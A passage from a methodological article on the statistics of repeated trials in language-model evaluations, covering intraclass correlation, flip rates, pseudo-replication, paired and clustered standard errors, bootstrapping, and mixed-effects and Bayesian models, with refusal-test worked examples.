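For yes-or-no outcomes, a variance such as 0.094 is easier for most readers to understand when doubled. The result is the self-disagreement rate, the chance that two trials of a randomly chosen prompt have different results. Its expected value doesn't change with the number of trials.

The flip rate is also easy to understand, but researchers use the name for two different quantities. Graham and colleagues use it for how often an answer differs from the model's most common answer to that question, while Larsen uses it for the share of prompts that receive more than one verdict. Larsen's version grows with the number of trials, because each extra trial is another chance for a different verdict. For the model that fails 2% of the time on every prompt, about 10% of prompts would show both outcomes in five trials, 33% in 20 and 64% in 50.

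| Model | Failure rate | ICC | Within-prompt variance | Self-disagreement | Prompts with both outcomes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at random on every prompt | 2% | 0 | 0.02 | 4% | 33% |
| Always fails on two prompts in 100 | 2% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Complies with everything | 100% | undefined | 0 | 0% | 0% |

None of the consistency measures can distinguish the last two models, so a report also has to give the failure rate. Larsen's results include a milder version of this problem. Of the four models in that study, Gemma 3 12B gave the most stable verdicts but refused the smallest share of harmful requests, 78.5%. Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% and was among the least stable.

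A flip rate also depends on the settings and the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 5.1% of prompts received more than one verdict across five seeds at temperature zero, and 23.6% did at temperature 1. Across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, this share was 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and 32% with a larger Llama model. Flip rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of trials, the same temperature and the same judge.

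Within-prompt variance is an average, so it can hide which prompts the model handles inconsistently. In the example with added jailbreaks, it halved from 0.15 to 0.075 because half of the prompts now always failed, though the model was no steadier on the rest. A chart of per-prompt failure rates avoids this problem, as does a breakdown by type of request. Larsen sorted prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 80% of its verdicts agreed. By that definition, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A developer could act on that finding, perhaps by first deciding how the model should respond to requests for song lyrics.

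## How does a trial-level analysis differ, and how should a difference be tested?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation, makes a model safer. The evaluator sends each of 40 harmful requests to the model 20 times under the old instructions (condition A) and 20 times under the new ones (condition B). The model complies in 96 of 800 trials under A and 64 of 800 under B, so the failure rates are 12% and 8%. The ICC is 0.5 in both conditions.

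These trials can help with three questions, and each question has its own statistic.

| Question | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the per-prompt scores stable? | ICC | 0.5 for one trial, 0.95 for a 20-trial average |
| How often does the model fail? | Failure rate and its standard error | 12% (3.7 points) and 8% (3.1 points) |
| Do the two conditions differ? | Difference and its standard error | 4 points (2.2 points) |

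A reliability of 0.95 shows that the prompt averages are stable, but not that the overall failure rates are precise. If the ICC were 0.9 and the rates stayed the same, the reliability of the prompt averages would rise to 0.99, but the standard error of the 12% would also rise, from 3.7 to 4.9 points. The more the prompts differ from one another, the more the overall rate depends on which 40 the evaluator picked. A high ICC also doesn't show that two conditions differ, since it could be just as high if the new instructions had no effect.

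### Four standard errors for one difference

The usual test divides the difference by its standard error to get z. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. An evaluator who pools the trials gets

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{800} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{800}} = 0.015 \qquad z = \frac{0.04}{0.015} \approx 2.7$$

The p-value is below 0.01, but the test treats 800 trials of 40 prompts as 800 independent observations, which is pseudo-replication. With an ICC of 0.5 and 20 trials per prompt, the design effect is 10.5, so each condition has the equivalent of about 76 independent trials. If A and B had used two separate sets of 40 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √10.5 times larger, or 4.8 points, and z would be 0.8.

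In fact both conditions used the same 40 prompts, which helps a great deal. An unlucky draw of difficult requests raises both failure rates and mostly cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a paired comparison as

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where r is the correlation between the two conditions' scores across prompts. With 20 trials per prompt, the scores are the per-prompt averages. If r is 0.8, the standard error is √(3.72² + 3.11² − 2 × 0.8 × 3.72 × 3.11), or 2.2 points, and z is 1.8. Pairing more than halves the standard error without a single extra trial. Miller calls this a "free" reduction and recommends it wherever practicable, because scores on the same questions are likely to be positively correlated even for unrelated models.

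If the evaluator only cares about these 40 requests, the standard error needs to include only the within-prompt variance, not the variance from choosing the requests. It is then 1.1 points, and z is 3.8.

| Analysis | Standard error | z | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled trials | 1.5 points | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.9 |
| Different prompts in each condition | 4.8 points | 0.8 | −5.5 to 13.5 |
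| Same prompts, claim about prompts in general | 2.2 points | 1.8 | −0.4 to 8.4 |
| Same prompts, claim about these 40 only | 1.1 points | 3.8 | 1.9 to 6.1 |

The last two rows are both correct. The new instructions almost certainly reduced failures on these 40 requests. But the true effect has an estimated standard deviation of about 12 points between requests, so another 40 requests might have shown a much smaller benefit or none. Running unlimited trials on the same 40 requests would raise z for prompts in general only from 1.8 to 2.0.

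In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two prompt templates. The median ICC was 0.744. The pooled interval for a model's score was typically about half the correct width for claims about new problems and twice the correct width for claims about the fixed set. With paired intervals that allowed for grouping, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard were not significant.

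### Repeated answers and the thermostat

Miller's paper sets out the mathematics behind the Anthropic post that introduced the "question universe". Its formula for the variance of an average is the one given earlier: the between-prompt variance divided by n, plus the within-prompt variance divided by nT. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the between-question variance is 1/12, the within-question variance is 1/6 and the ICC is one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the average by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question and computing the standard error from those averages. A pooled standard error over all the answers is "inconsistent", meaning it doesn't approach the right value even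 with unlimited data.

If the model answers with a single token, as on many multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can read the probability of the correct token directly, which removes the within-question variance. This is rarely possible on a refusal test, where the verdict depends on the whole answer.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" On a true-or-false test with one-token answers and the same evenly spread chances of being right, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total stays at 1/4. An evaluator who samples one answer per question therefore gains nothing, and one who samples many can no longer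 reduce the variance by averaging them.

The average can also shift. If the chances of a correct answer range from one third to 1, the accuracy is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0, and the between-question variance grows about fivefold. For a refusal test, this bias is the bigger danger, because a request that produces a harmful answer 30% of the time at an ordinary temperature may never produce one at temperature 0.

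Wang found the same tradeoff in real data from CRUXEval, a test of whether models understand code. In paired comparisons between models, most of the noise came from variation among repeated answers at temperature 0.8, but from the choice of questions at temperature 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

### Pairing and averaging together

Pairing removes the between-prompt variance that the two conditions share, but not the within-prompt variance, because the random draws under A are independent of those under B. Averaging over repeated trials reduces only the within-prompt variance. In the 40-prompt example, the difference between one trial under A and one under B has a between-prompt variance of 0.016 and a within-prompt variance of 0.090. Its ICC is therefore about 0.15, compared with 0.5 for each condition. Repeated trials thus help more when comparing two conditions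 than when measuring either one.

Wang reports that this pattern is typical. In paired comparisons across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, the noise from repeated answers usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between models with an accuracy near 50%. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of these data come from tests of correctness, so Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of evaluation. It seems likely to hold for refusal tests at ordinary temperatures that compare two versions of the same model, since both versions probably fail on many of the same prompts.

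The ICC of the difference doesn't show whether the average difference is zero. In a July 2026 engineering post, the job-search company Indeed compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, using five runs per question. On mathematics, reasoning made Qwen 3 8B about 1 point worse, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6 points, although the differences had an ICC of only 0.02. On biology, the differences for Qwen 2.5 7B had an ICC of 0.58, but the average change was −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 1.8. Reasoning consistently helped on some biology questions and hurt on others, and the effects nearly cancelled.

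### Averages, clusters and resampled prompts

The simplest valid test averages the 20 trials of each prompt under each condition, subtracts one average from the other, and applies a paired t-test to the 40 differences. Each prompt contributes one difference, so the sample size is 40 rather than 800. In the example this gives a t of 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.08.

Keeping one row per trial is also sound, as long as the analysis allows for the grouping. Clustered standard errors do this by adding up each prompt's deviations from the overall mean before squaring them:

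$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{nT}\sqrt{\sum_i \Big(\sum_j (y_{ij} - \bar y)\Big)^2} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i (\bar y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

The second form follows because a prompt's T deviations add up to T times the deviation of its average. The number of trials cancels, leaving almost exactly the standard error of the prompt averages, except that the ordinary formula divides by √(n(n − 1)) instead of n. The clustered standard error is therefore 1.3% smaller with 40 prompts and 13% smaller with four. Most statistical software can correct for this.

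When comparing conditions, the analyst has to put all 40 trials of a prompt, 20 from each condition, into one cluster. Treating "prompt 7 under A" and "prompt 7 under B" as separate clusters ignores the pairing and returns the standard error to 4.8 points. The two approaches also differ if prompts have different numbers of trials, because averaging within each prompt first gives every prompt equal weight, while a trial-level average gives more weight to prompts with more trials.

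Miller's best-known figure for clustering comes from questions that share a passage, not from repeated trials. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a software library for comparing models, cites that figure as a measurement of repeated sampling. The same correction applies to shared passages and repeated trials, but the design effects differ, so the factor of three doesn't carry over.

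Another method is the bootstrap, which draws new data sets from the existing one and measures how much the result varies. The analyst draws 40 prompts with replacement from the original 40, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps all its trials from both conditions. The analyst calculates the difference between conditions in each new data set and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences forms the confidence interval.

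Because trials are random too, one might also resample them. Indeed tested this and other variants in simulations with 200 inputs, five runs of each and a true accuracy of 70%. Coverage, the share of simulations in which the interval contained the true value, should be 95%.

| What the bootstrap draws | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Whole inputs with all their runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
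| Inputs, then runs within each input | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Inputs, then one run from each | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Inputs, each represented by its most common answer | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Resampling the trials counts their noise twice, because the original averages already contain it. The last method fails completely because it estimates the accuracy of a majority vote, which is higher than that of a single answer. The majority-vote accuracy would be the right quantity to estimate if the deployed system also took a vote.

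The simulation exaggerates the difference between the methods because its ICC was only 0.025. In the 40-prompt example, resampling trials as well as prompts would widen the interval by about 2% for one failure rate and about 10% for the paired difference. Zhou and colleagues resampled runs within problems, so a few of their 12 unresolved gaps might be resolved by resampling problems alone.

An ordinary normal interval computed from the prompt averages had 94.7% coverage and an average width of 5.9 points, nearly the same as the bootstrap. For a failure rate or a difference between two rates, the choice among prompt averages, clustered standard errors and the prompt bootstrap makes little difference when there are many prompts with the same number of trials each. The bootstrap is more convenient for statistics without a simple formula.

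### Mixed-effects logistic models

Statisticians call the logistic model described earlier, with its random effect for each prompt, a mixed-effects model. Adding a term for the condition turns it into a test. For the example, with c equal to 0 under condition A and 1 under condition B, it could be

$$\log\frac{p_{ic}}{1 - p_{ic}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c + u_i + v_i c$$

The failure rate of prompt i under condition c is p. How prone a prompt is to fail in general is u, and v is how much the effect of the new instructions on that prompt differs from the average effect, β₁. Both u and v are normally distributed across prompts.

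Many analyses include u but leave out v, which assumes that the new instructions change the log-odds of failure by the same amount for every prompt. If the effect varies between prompts, the standard error of β₁ is too small for a claim about prompts in general. In a linear version of the model, z for the 40-prompt example is about 3.6 without v, close to the 3.8 for a fixed list, and returns to 1.8 with v. An analysis can therefore allow for grouping and still involve a subtler form of pseudo-replication, so a report should specify which terms vary by prompt.

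The estimate β₁ is the change in log-odds for a given prompt, and its odds ratio is usually further from 1 than the one computed from the overall failure rates. The predicted failure rates under each condition are more useful to readers.

Mixed models can handle missing trials and include other influences, such as the type of request. NIST, the US standards institute, compared them with simpler methods in its report AI 800-3, using real and simulated benchmark data. Well-specified mixed models gave similar accuracy estimates and measured uncertainty more efficiently. They depend on more assumptions but offer ways to check some of them. For a complete table with one comparison, the gain over a paired t-test will probably be small.

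### Too few prompts for a normal interval

All the intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the theorem for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

A simulation study tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations. It used 100 true success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, with 200 data sets per rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also did badly. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, and a simple Bayesian interval both contained the true rate close to 95% of the time.

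Indeed's normal intervals did not have this problem with 100 or more inputs, probably because the true accuracy in those simulations was 70%. Normal intervals are least reliable when the true rate is near 0% or 100%, and safety failure rates are often near 0%. With a true failure rate of 2% and one trial for each of 100 prompts, there is a 13% chance of observing no failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval contains only 0%.

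Repeated trials don't fix this. If the model in the 40-prompt example had refused all 800 times under condition B, the clustered standard error would also be zero. A Wilson interval for 0 failures in 800 independent trials has an upper limit of 0.5%, but these trials aren't independent. Counting only the 40 prompts gives an upper limit of 8.8%, which is the safe figure because the ICC can't be estimated from data without failures.

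Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, where each group has its own success rate. Neither the ordinary normal interval nor Miller's clustered version had the right coverage in small samples. In paired comparisons of two models, the non-Bayesian methods again fell well short of the right coverage.

This matters for the 40-prompt example because a few prompts produce most of the failures. If the failure rates under condition A follow a beta distribution with a mean of 12% and an ICC of 0.5, about 26 of the 40 prompts will produce no failures in 20 trials. Averages of such lopsided data approach a normal distribution slowly, so the p-value of 0.08 is only approximate.

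The paper's main simulations gave Bayesian methods a slight advantage, because the Bayesian intervals assumed the same distribution of success rates that had generated the data. Such intervals have the right average coverage almost by construction. When Bowyer and colleagues generated data from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals' coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the normal intervals. The paired simulations used one answer per question, so they don't show exactly how a test on 20-trial averages behaves.

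Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Miller's formulas assume a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept them for tests with thousands. But Miller thinks the normal formula is usually enough and bootstrapping unnecessary, while Bowyer and colleagues reject both methods for small tests. A test with 40 prompts is small enough for their warning to apply.

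A permutation test is another option for small paired comparisons, and the library that Chandrahas describes includes one. If the new instructions had no effect, each prompt's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs of the 40 differences at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. The evaluator has to average each prompt's trials first, because flipping each trial's sign separately would be pseudo-replication again.

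### Hierarchical Bayesian and beta-binomial models

For grouped data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial described earlier, written in terms of its mean θ and a concentration d = α + β. The analyst starts with a broad prior for θ and d, and the data narrow it. If there are too few prompts to estimate the ICC well, the interval for θ widens, whereas a design effect computed from a single estimated ICC ignores that uncertainty.

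For two conditions on the same prompts, the Bayesian version of the mixed logistic model is more suitable because it can include both u and v. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework of this kind, developed at the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with several nested levels. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a conference paper, compares models implemented in the HiBayES package with the prompt bootstrap. The models' estimates of the benefit of reasoning shifted a quarter as much between data regimes as the bootstrap's did. In a complete table like the 40-prompt example, the methods should agree much more closely.

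These models can also be wrong. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, point out that conventional analyses assume the prompts are independent. They group similar prompts by their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and add the groups to the model as another level. In tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced errors by 4% to 73%. A beta-binomial model given only the prompt labels would not account for these groups. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, the beta-binomial model still underestimated the judges' total error rate in 26 of 42 settings.

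The Rasch model, from educational testing, covers many AI models and tasks at once. It sets the log-odds of success equal to the AI model's ability minus the task's difficulty. With a plain binomial likelihood, those two numbers fix the success rate, so an AI model can't be unexpectedly good at one task. The beta-binomial version lets the rate scatter around the prediction and adds one parameter for the amount of scatter. This scatter plays much the same role as v in the mixed model.

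Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted both versions to results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The beta-binomial version fitted markedly better on both. The ranking of agents barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. An evaluator who uses them could therefore rank the agents correctly and still be far too confident about whether two agents with adjacent ranks differ.

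*HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding real software vulnerabilities, supports this with a third data set. It compares the statistical models by expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts unseen data. The beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 units higher than the binomial one (standard error 21). Letting some vulnerabilities separate strong and weak systems more sharply than others accounted for only 45 of those units, so most of the extra scatter has some other source.

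### How large the parts are

The assumed ICC of 0.5 is realistic for language models. Wang found that a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is a model's accuracy, fits the spread of success rates across questions well. These parameters add up to 1, so the ICC is 0.5 at any accuracy. In real tests, the ICC varies around this value, depending on the temperature and the questions.

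Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured the parts of the variance for an open-ended task. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 trials of each version on each model. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and fluency was the number of ideas in an answer.

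| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated trials | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For a single model, the between-prompt variance is the sum of the prompt and combination rows. The average ICC within a model is therefore about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for fluency, both computed from the same answers. Originality scores are so stable partly because each one averages all of the roughly 48 ideas in an answer.

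Haase and colleagues conclude that drawing a single sample per prompt risks confusing noise with real effects, and their results support this, especially for fluency. However, their ten prompts are versions of one request, so the results show how much wording matters for that request but not how much outputs differ between requests.

The choice of error term also makes a large difference to their significance tests. For the effect of the prompt on originality, they report an F statistic of 4,001, where a value near 1 would mean no effect. That test uses the scatter of single trials as its error term, which suits a claim about these 12 models. For a claim about models in general, the error term should be how much the prompt's effect varies between models. With that error term, the published variance shares imply that F falls from 4,001 to about 37 for originality and from 166 to about 5.5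 for fluency. Both effects remain significant, but a weaker one might not have.

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) studied AI4Math, a set of 105 mathematics problems. Eight models answered each problem three times at temperature 0.7, in English and Spanish and with two prompt styles. Across the 32 combinations of model, language and prompt style, the ICC ranged from 0.48 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.68.

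The paper contains both a sound trial-level analysis and an unsound one. The sound one is a mixed-effects logistic model with a random term for each problem, which accounts for the correlation among the three answers to the same problem. But it has no term for how the gap between two models varies across problems, so its tests are better suited to these 105 problems than to mathematics in general. The unsound analysis computes the intervals around the accuracies by pooling all 315 answers as if they were independent. Grok-4, the best model, scored 79.7% with an interval from 74.9% to 83.8%. Grok-4's ICC was at least 0.77 in most settings, which would make the correct interval for problems in general about 1.6 times as wide.

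Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues found that ten of twelve single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three-run ranking. They conclude that single-run leaderboards are brittle. But eight models form 28 pairs, and a ranking counts as unstable even if only two nearly tied models swap places. The study also judged single runs against the three-run result, so it can't show that three runs are enough. None of the significant differences between models disappeared when the analysis used one run instead of three, because those differences were large.

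They also report that the standard error fell by only 5% from one run to three, which is inconsistent with their statement that it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs. That rule would give a fall of 42%. For a claim about new problems, an ICC of 0.68 predicts a fall of about 11%, which is a better guide than either figure to what two extra runs would add.

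## Can a reliability figure be reported for only a few conditions?

Evaluators compute the ICC over conditions as well as prompts, to show that a test distinguishes one system prompt or model from another. A study usually has far fewer conditions than prompts. Suppose an evaluator sends one harmful request ten times under each of five system prompts, and a judge model scores every answer for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The mean scores are 18, 26, 31, 38 and 44, and answers under the same system prompt have a standard deviation of 8 points.

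The one-way formula works as before, with one row for each system prompt. The five means have a variance of 102.8, so MSB is 10 × 102.8 = 1,028, and MSW is 8² = 64. The single-trial ICC is (1,028 − 64) / (1,028 + 9 × 64), or 0.60. This calculation is valid, but an estimate from five system prompts is very uncertain.

### An interval from the F distribution

The interval starts from the expected values of MSB and MSW given earlier. If the ICC is ρ, the first divided by the second is

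$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + T\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}} = \frac{1 + (T-1)\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The observed ratio F₀ = MSB/MSW differs from this true ratio by chance. If the scores are normally distributed, then F₀ divided by the true ratio follows an F distribution, a standard curve that depends only on two counts known as degrees of freedom. For n conditions with T trials each, these are n − 1 and n(T − 1). Let F_low and F_high be the points that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the curve. Solving for ρ gives the limits of a 95% interval:

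$$\rho_{\text{lower}} = \frac{F_0/F_{\text{high}} - 1}{F_0/F_{\text{high}} + T - 1} \qquad \rho_{\text{upper}} = \frac{F_0/F_{\text{low}} - 1}{F_0/F_{\text{low}} + T - 1}$$

With five conditions and ten trials each, an estimated ICC of 0.6 has an interval from 0.30 to 0.93, which runs from poor to excellent by Koo and Li's labels. The degrees of freedom are 4 and 45, so F_low is 0.119 and F_high is 3.086. An ICC of 0.6 corresponds to an F₀ of 16, so the lower limit is (5.18 − 1) / (5.18 + 9) and the upper limit is (134 − 1) / (134 + 9). An estimate of 0.9 corresponds to an F₀ of 91 and has an interval from 0.74 to 0.99.

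The next table keeps the estimate at 0.6 and changes the numbers of conditions and trials.

| Conditions | Trials of each | Total answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.30 to 0.93 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

Running ten times as many trials on the same five system prompts barely narrows the interval. The extra trials make each of the five means more precise, but even five exact means give a poor estimate of how much system prompts vary. Spreading the same total of 500 answers over 50 system prompts makes the interval less than half as wide.

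### How many conditions an ICC needs

Medical researchers face the same problem when deciding how many patients to recruit for a reliability study. In *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024) compared eight kinds of interval in simulations with 20 to 100 participants. They recommend the F-based interval, which had close to 95% coverage in almost every setting.

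The most common method instead takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. It assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the true value, which they can't do near the maximum of 1. For five conditions with ten trials each and an estimate of 0.9, this method gives an interval from 0.78 to 1.02. Among cases with an ICC of at least 0.7 and more than two measurements per participant, its coverage was acceptable only when the ICC was 0.9 and there were about 80 or more participants.

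The common method does have a simple planning formula, which Mondal and colleagues credit to Bonett. For an expected ICC of ρ and a 95% interval of total width w, the number of units needed is approximately

$$n = 1 + \frac{8 \times 1.96^2\,(1-\rho)^2\,[1+(T-1)\rho]^2}{T(T-1)\,w^2}$$

Mondal and colleagues also used a computer search to find how many units the F-based interval needs. For an expected ICC of 0.7 and an interval width of 0.2, a study needs 103 units with two measurements each, 67 with three or 47 with six. As T grows, the formula approaches a minimum of about 35 units, so a study of five or eight conditions could not reach that precision however many trials it ran.

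An ICC close to 1 is easier to estimate. At an expected ICC of 0.9, nine units with six measurements each are enough to give an interval 0.2 wide on average, but a 90% chance of an interval that narrow requires 19 units. These figures also depend on guessing the ICC in advance, and an evaluator who expects 0.9 and gets 0.7 will have far too few conditions.

The F-based interval is exact only if the scores are normally distributed and have the same variance within every condition. According to Mondal and colleagues, unequal variances make the interval less accurate than non-normal scores do. Refusal data break both assumptions, since each outcome is binary and its variance is 0.02 for a condition that fails 2% of the time but 0.25 for one that fails half the time. The interval is therefore a rough guide for failure rates. Scores that each average many answers come closer to meeting the assumptions.

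Two follow-up papers deal with the two-way agreement form of the ICC, where the same judges score every unit. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, say that choosing a confidence interval for this form is challenging. Mondal, Cassese and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient*, give a procedure for planning tests of whether this ICC exceeds a set value.

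### Five system prompts, or system prompts in general

The interval from 0.30 to 0.93 treats the five system prompts as a random sample of system prompts. Often the evaluator is interested only in those five, perhaps because a company has to choose one of them. As with prompts, the conditions can then be treated as a fixed list, and the reliability figure applies only to those five rather than to system prompts in general.

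"These conditions keep their scores when resampled" is a claim about a fixed list, so only the variation between trials matters, and extra trials are well worth running. The standard error of each mean is 8/√10, or 2.5 points, with ten trials and 0.8 points with 100. The 6-point gap between the two highest means is 1.7 standard errors of the difference with ten trials and 5.3 with 100.

"Conditions of this kind are reliably distinguished" is a claim about conditions that the evaluator hasn't tested. Supporting it requires testing many conditions that represent some wider set. Five system prompts that an evaluator made up don't, strictly speaking, represent any such set. If the evaluator deliberately varied them from very strict to very permissive, they will differ more than the prompts developers actually use, and the ICC will be higher than it would be for ordinary system prompts.

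An interval for the ICC can be calculated for either claim. For the fixed list, the calculation uses a noncentral F distribution, which holds the five true means constant while the trials vary.

| Claim | 10 trials of each | 100 trials of each |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts of this kind | 0.30 to 0.93 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| These five system prompts | about 0.40 to 0.73 | about 0.55 to 0.65 |

A report that gives "ICC 0.60 (0.55 to 0.65)" without saying which claim the figure supports appears to show how well the test separates system prompts in general, when it has only measured five of them well. Similarly, if a user of Liu and colleagues' R package asks for absolute agreement among a fixed set of raters, the software warns that the conclusions apply only to those raters.

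### High reliability from averaging alone

Reports on a few conditions often have hundreds of trials per condition, and this makes the averaged coefficient especially misleading. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single-trial ICC of 0.05 with 200 trials per condition becomes

$$\frac{200 \times 0.05}{1 + 199 \times 0.05} = \frac{10}{10.95} \approx 0.91$$

The condition accounts for only 5% of the variation in single answers, but a reported reliability of 0.91 would be accurate. With 2,000 trials, an ICC of 0.005 would give the same figure. If the conditions differ at all, evaluators can bring the averaged coefficient as close to 1 as they like by running more trials.

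The 0.91 is correct, and it means that another 200 trials of each condition would produce very similar averages. It doesn't mean that the differences between conditions are large, or that a user would notice them in one answer. If the study had five conditions, the 95% interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.99 for the averaged coefficient and from 0.02 to 0.32 for the single-trial one. The first interval looks much more favorable, although both describe the same data.

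Liu and colleagues' software documentation omits the observed ratio F₀ from the interval for the one-way averaged coefficient, so the formula would give the same limits for every study with the same numbers of units and trials. The correct limits are 1 − F_high/F₀ and 1 − F_low/F₀.

*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) shows the effect of averaging on a large scale. The study used 15 recorded call-centre conversations, cut into 552 segments. Three models that accept audio rated each segment four times, at a temperature of 0.3, on up to 213 measures of the speaker's emotions, engagement, intentions and similar states. The table shows how many of these measures had an ICC of at least 0.9.

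| Model | One run | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 | 98 |
| GPT-4o audio | 88 | 159 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 126 | 156 |

Krzemińska and colleagues say that averaging "mechanically inflates the coefficient", so the difference between the two columns does not mean that any model became steadier. They recommend the single-run figure for systems that respond to a caller during the conversation, because such a system makes one rating and acts on it. The averaged figure is useful for analysing calls afterwards, when there is time to run the model several times.

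The results for one group of measures match the formula almost exactly. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 measures of when a system should change its approach had single-run ICCs of 0.38 to 0.85 and four-run ICCs of 0.71 to 0.96. The highest four-run ICCs in the study exceed 0.999, which requires a single-run ICC of at least 0.996. Some of the published figures are inconsistent with each other. GPT-4o audio's 12 personalization measures have single-run ICCs of 0.78 to 0.96, which should give four-run ICCs of 0.93 to 0.99, but the paper lists 0.999 for all of them. Readers can catch such a discrepancy because the paper reports both coefficients.

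Averaging also did little to make the models agree with one another. For 89 measures, the four-run average had an ICC of at least 0.9 in all three models, but the values were nearly identical across models for only 19 of these. This is possible because a high ICC here shows that each model's ratings are repeatable, and models with repeatable ratings can still rate the same caller differently.

The study has 552 segments, far more units than a comparison of five system prompts. But the segments come from only 15 calls, and segments from the same call share a caller and a topic. For a claim about calls in general, the number of independent units is closer to 15 than to 552.

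### Sixteen cells from eight models

A high ICC from a small set of conditions can also come from one or two conditions that differ greatly from the rest. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) presents a benchmark of defeasible reasoning, in which new evidence can overturn an earlier conclusion. A program generates the test conversations, so changing the random seed produces a new set. To check that scores don't depend on the seed, the researchers tested eight models on 20 sets of 30 conversations for each of two types of task, default reasoning and linear inheritance.

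The eight models and two task types form 16 cells, each with 20 accuracy scores. Sadhu and colleagues report an ICC(2,1) of 0.949, with a 95% interval from 0.938 to 0.963. They conclude that the benchmark's scores reflect consistent behaviour and stable properties of the models.

The 20 scores in a cell come from different conversations, because each seed produces new ones. The variation within a cell therefore includes both the choice of items and any randomness in the answers. This makes the check more demanding than asking the same questions 20 times, and an appropriate test of the claim that another set of items of the same kind would give similar scores.

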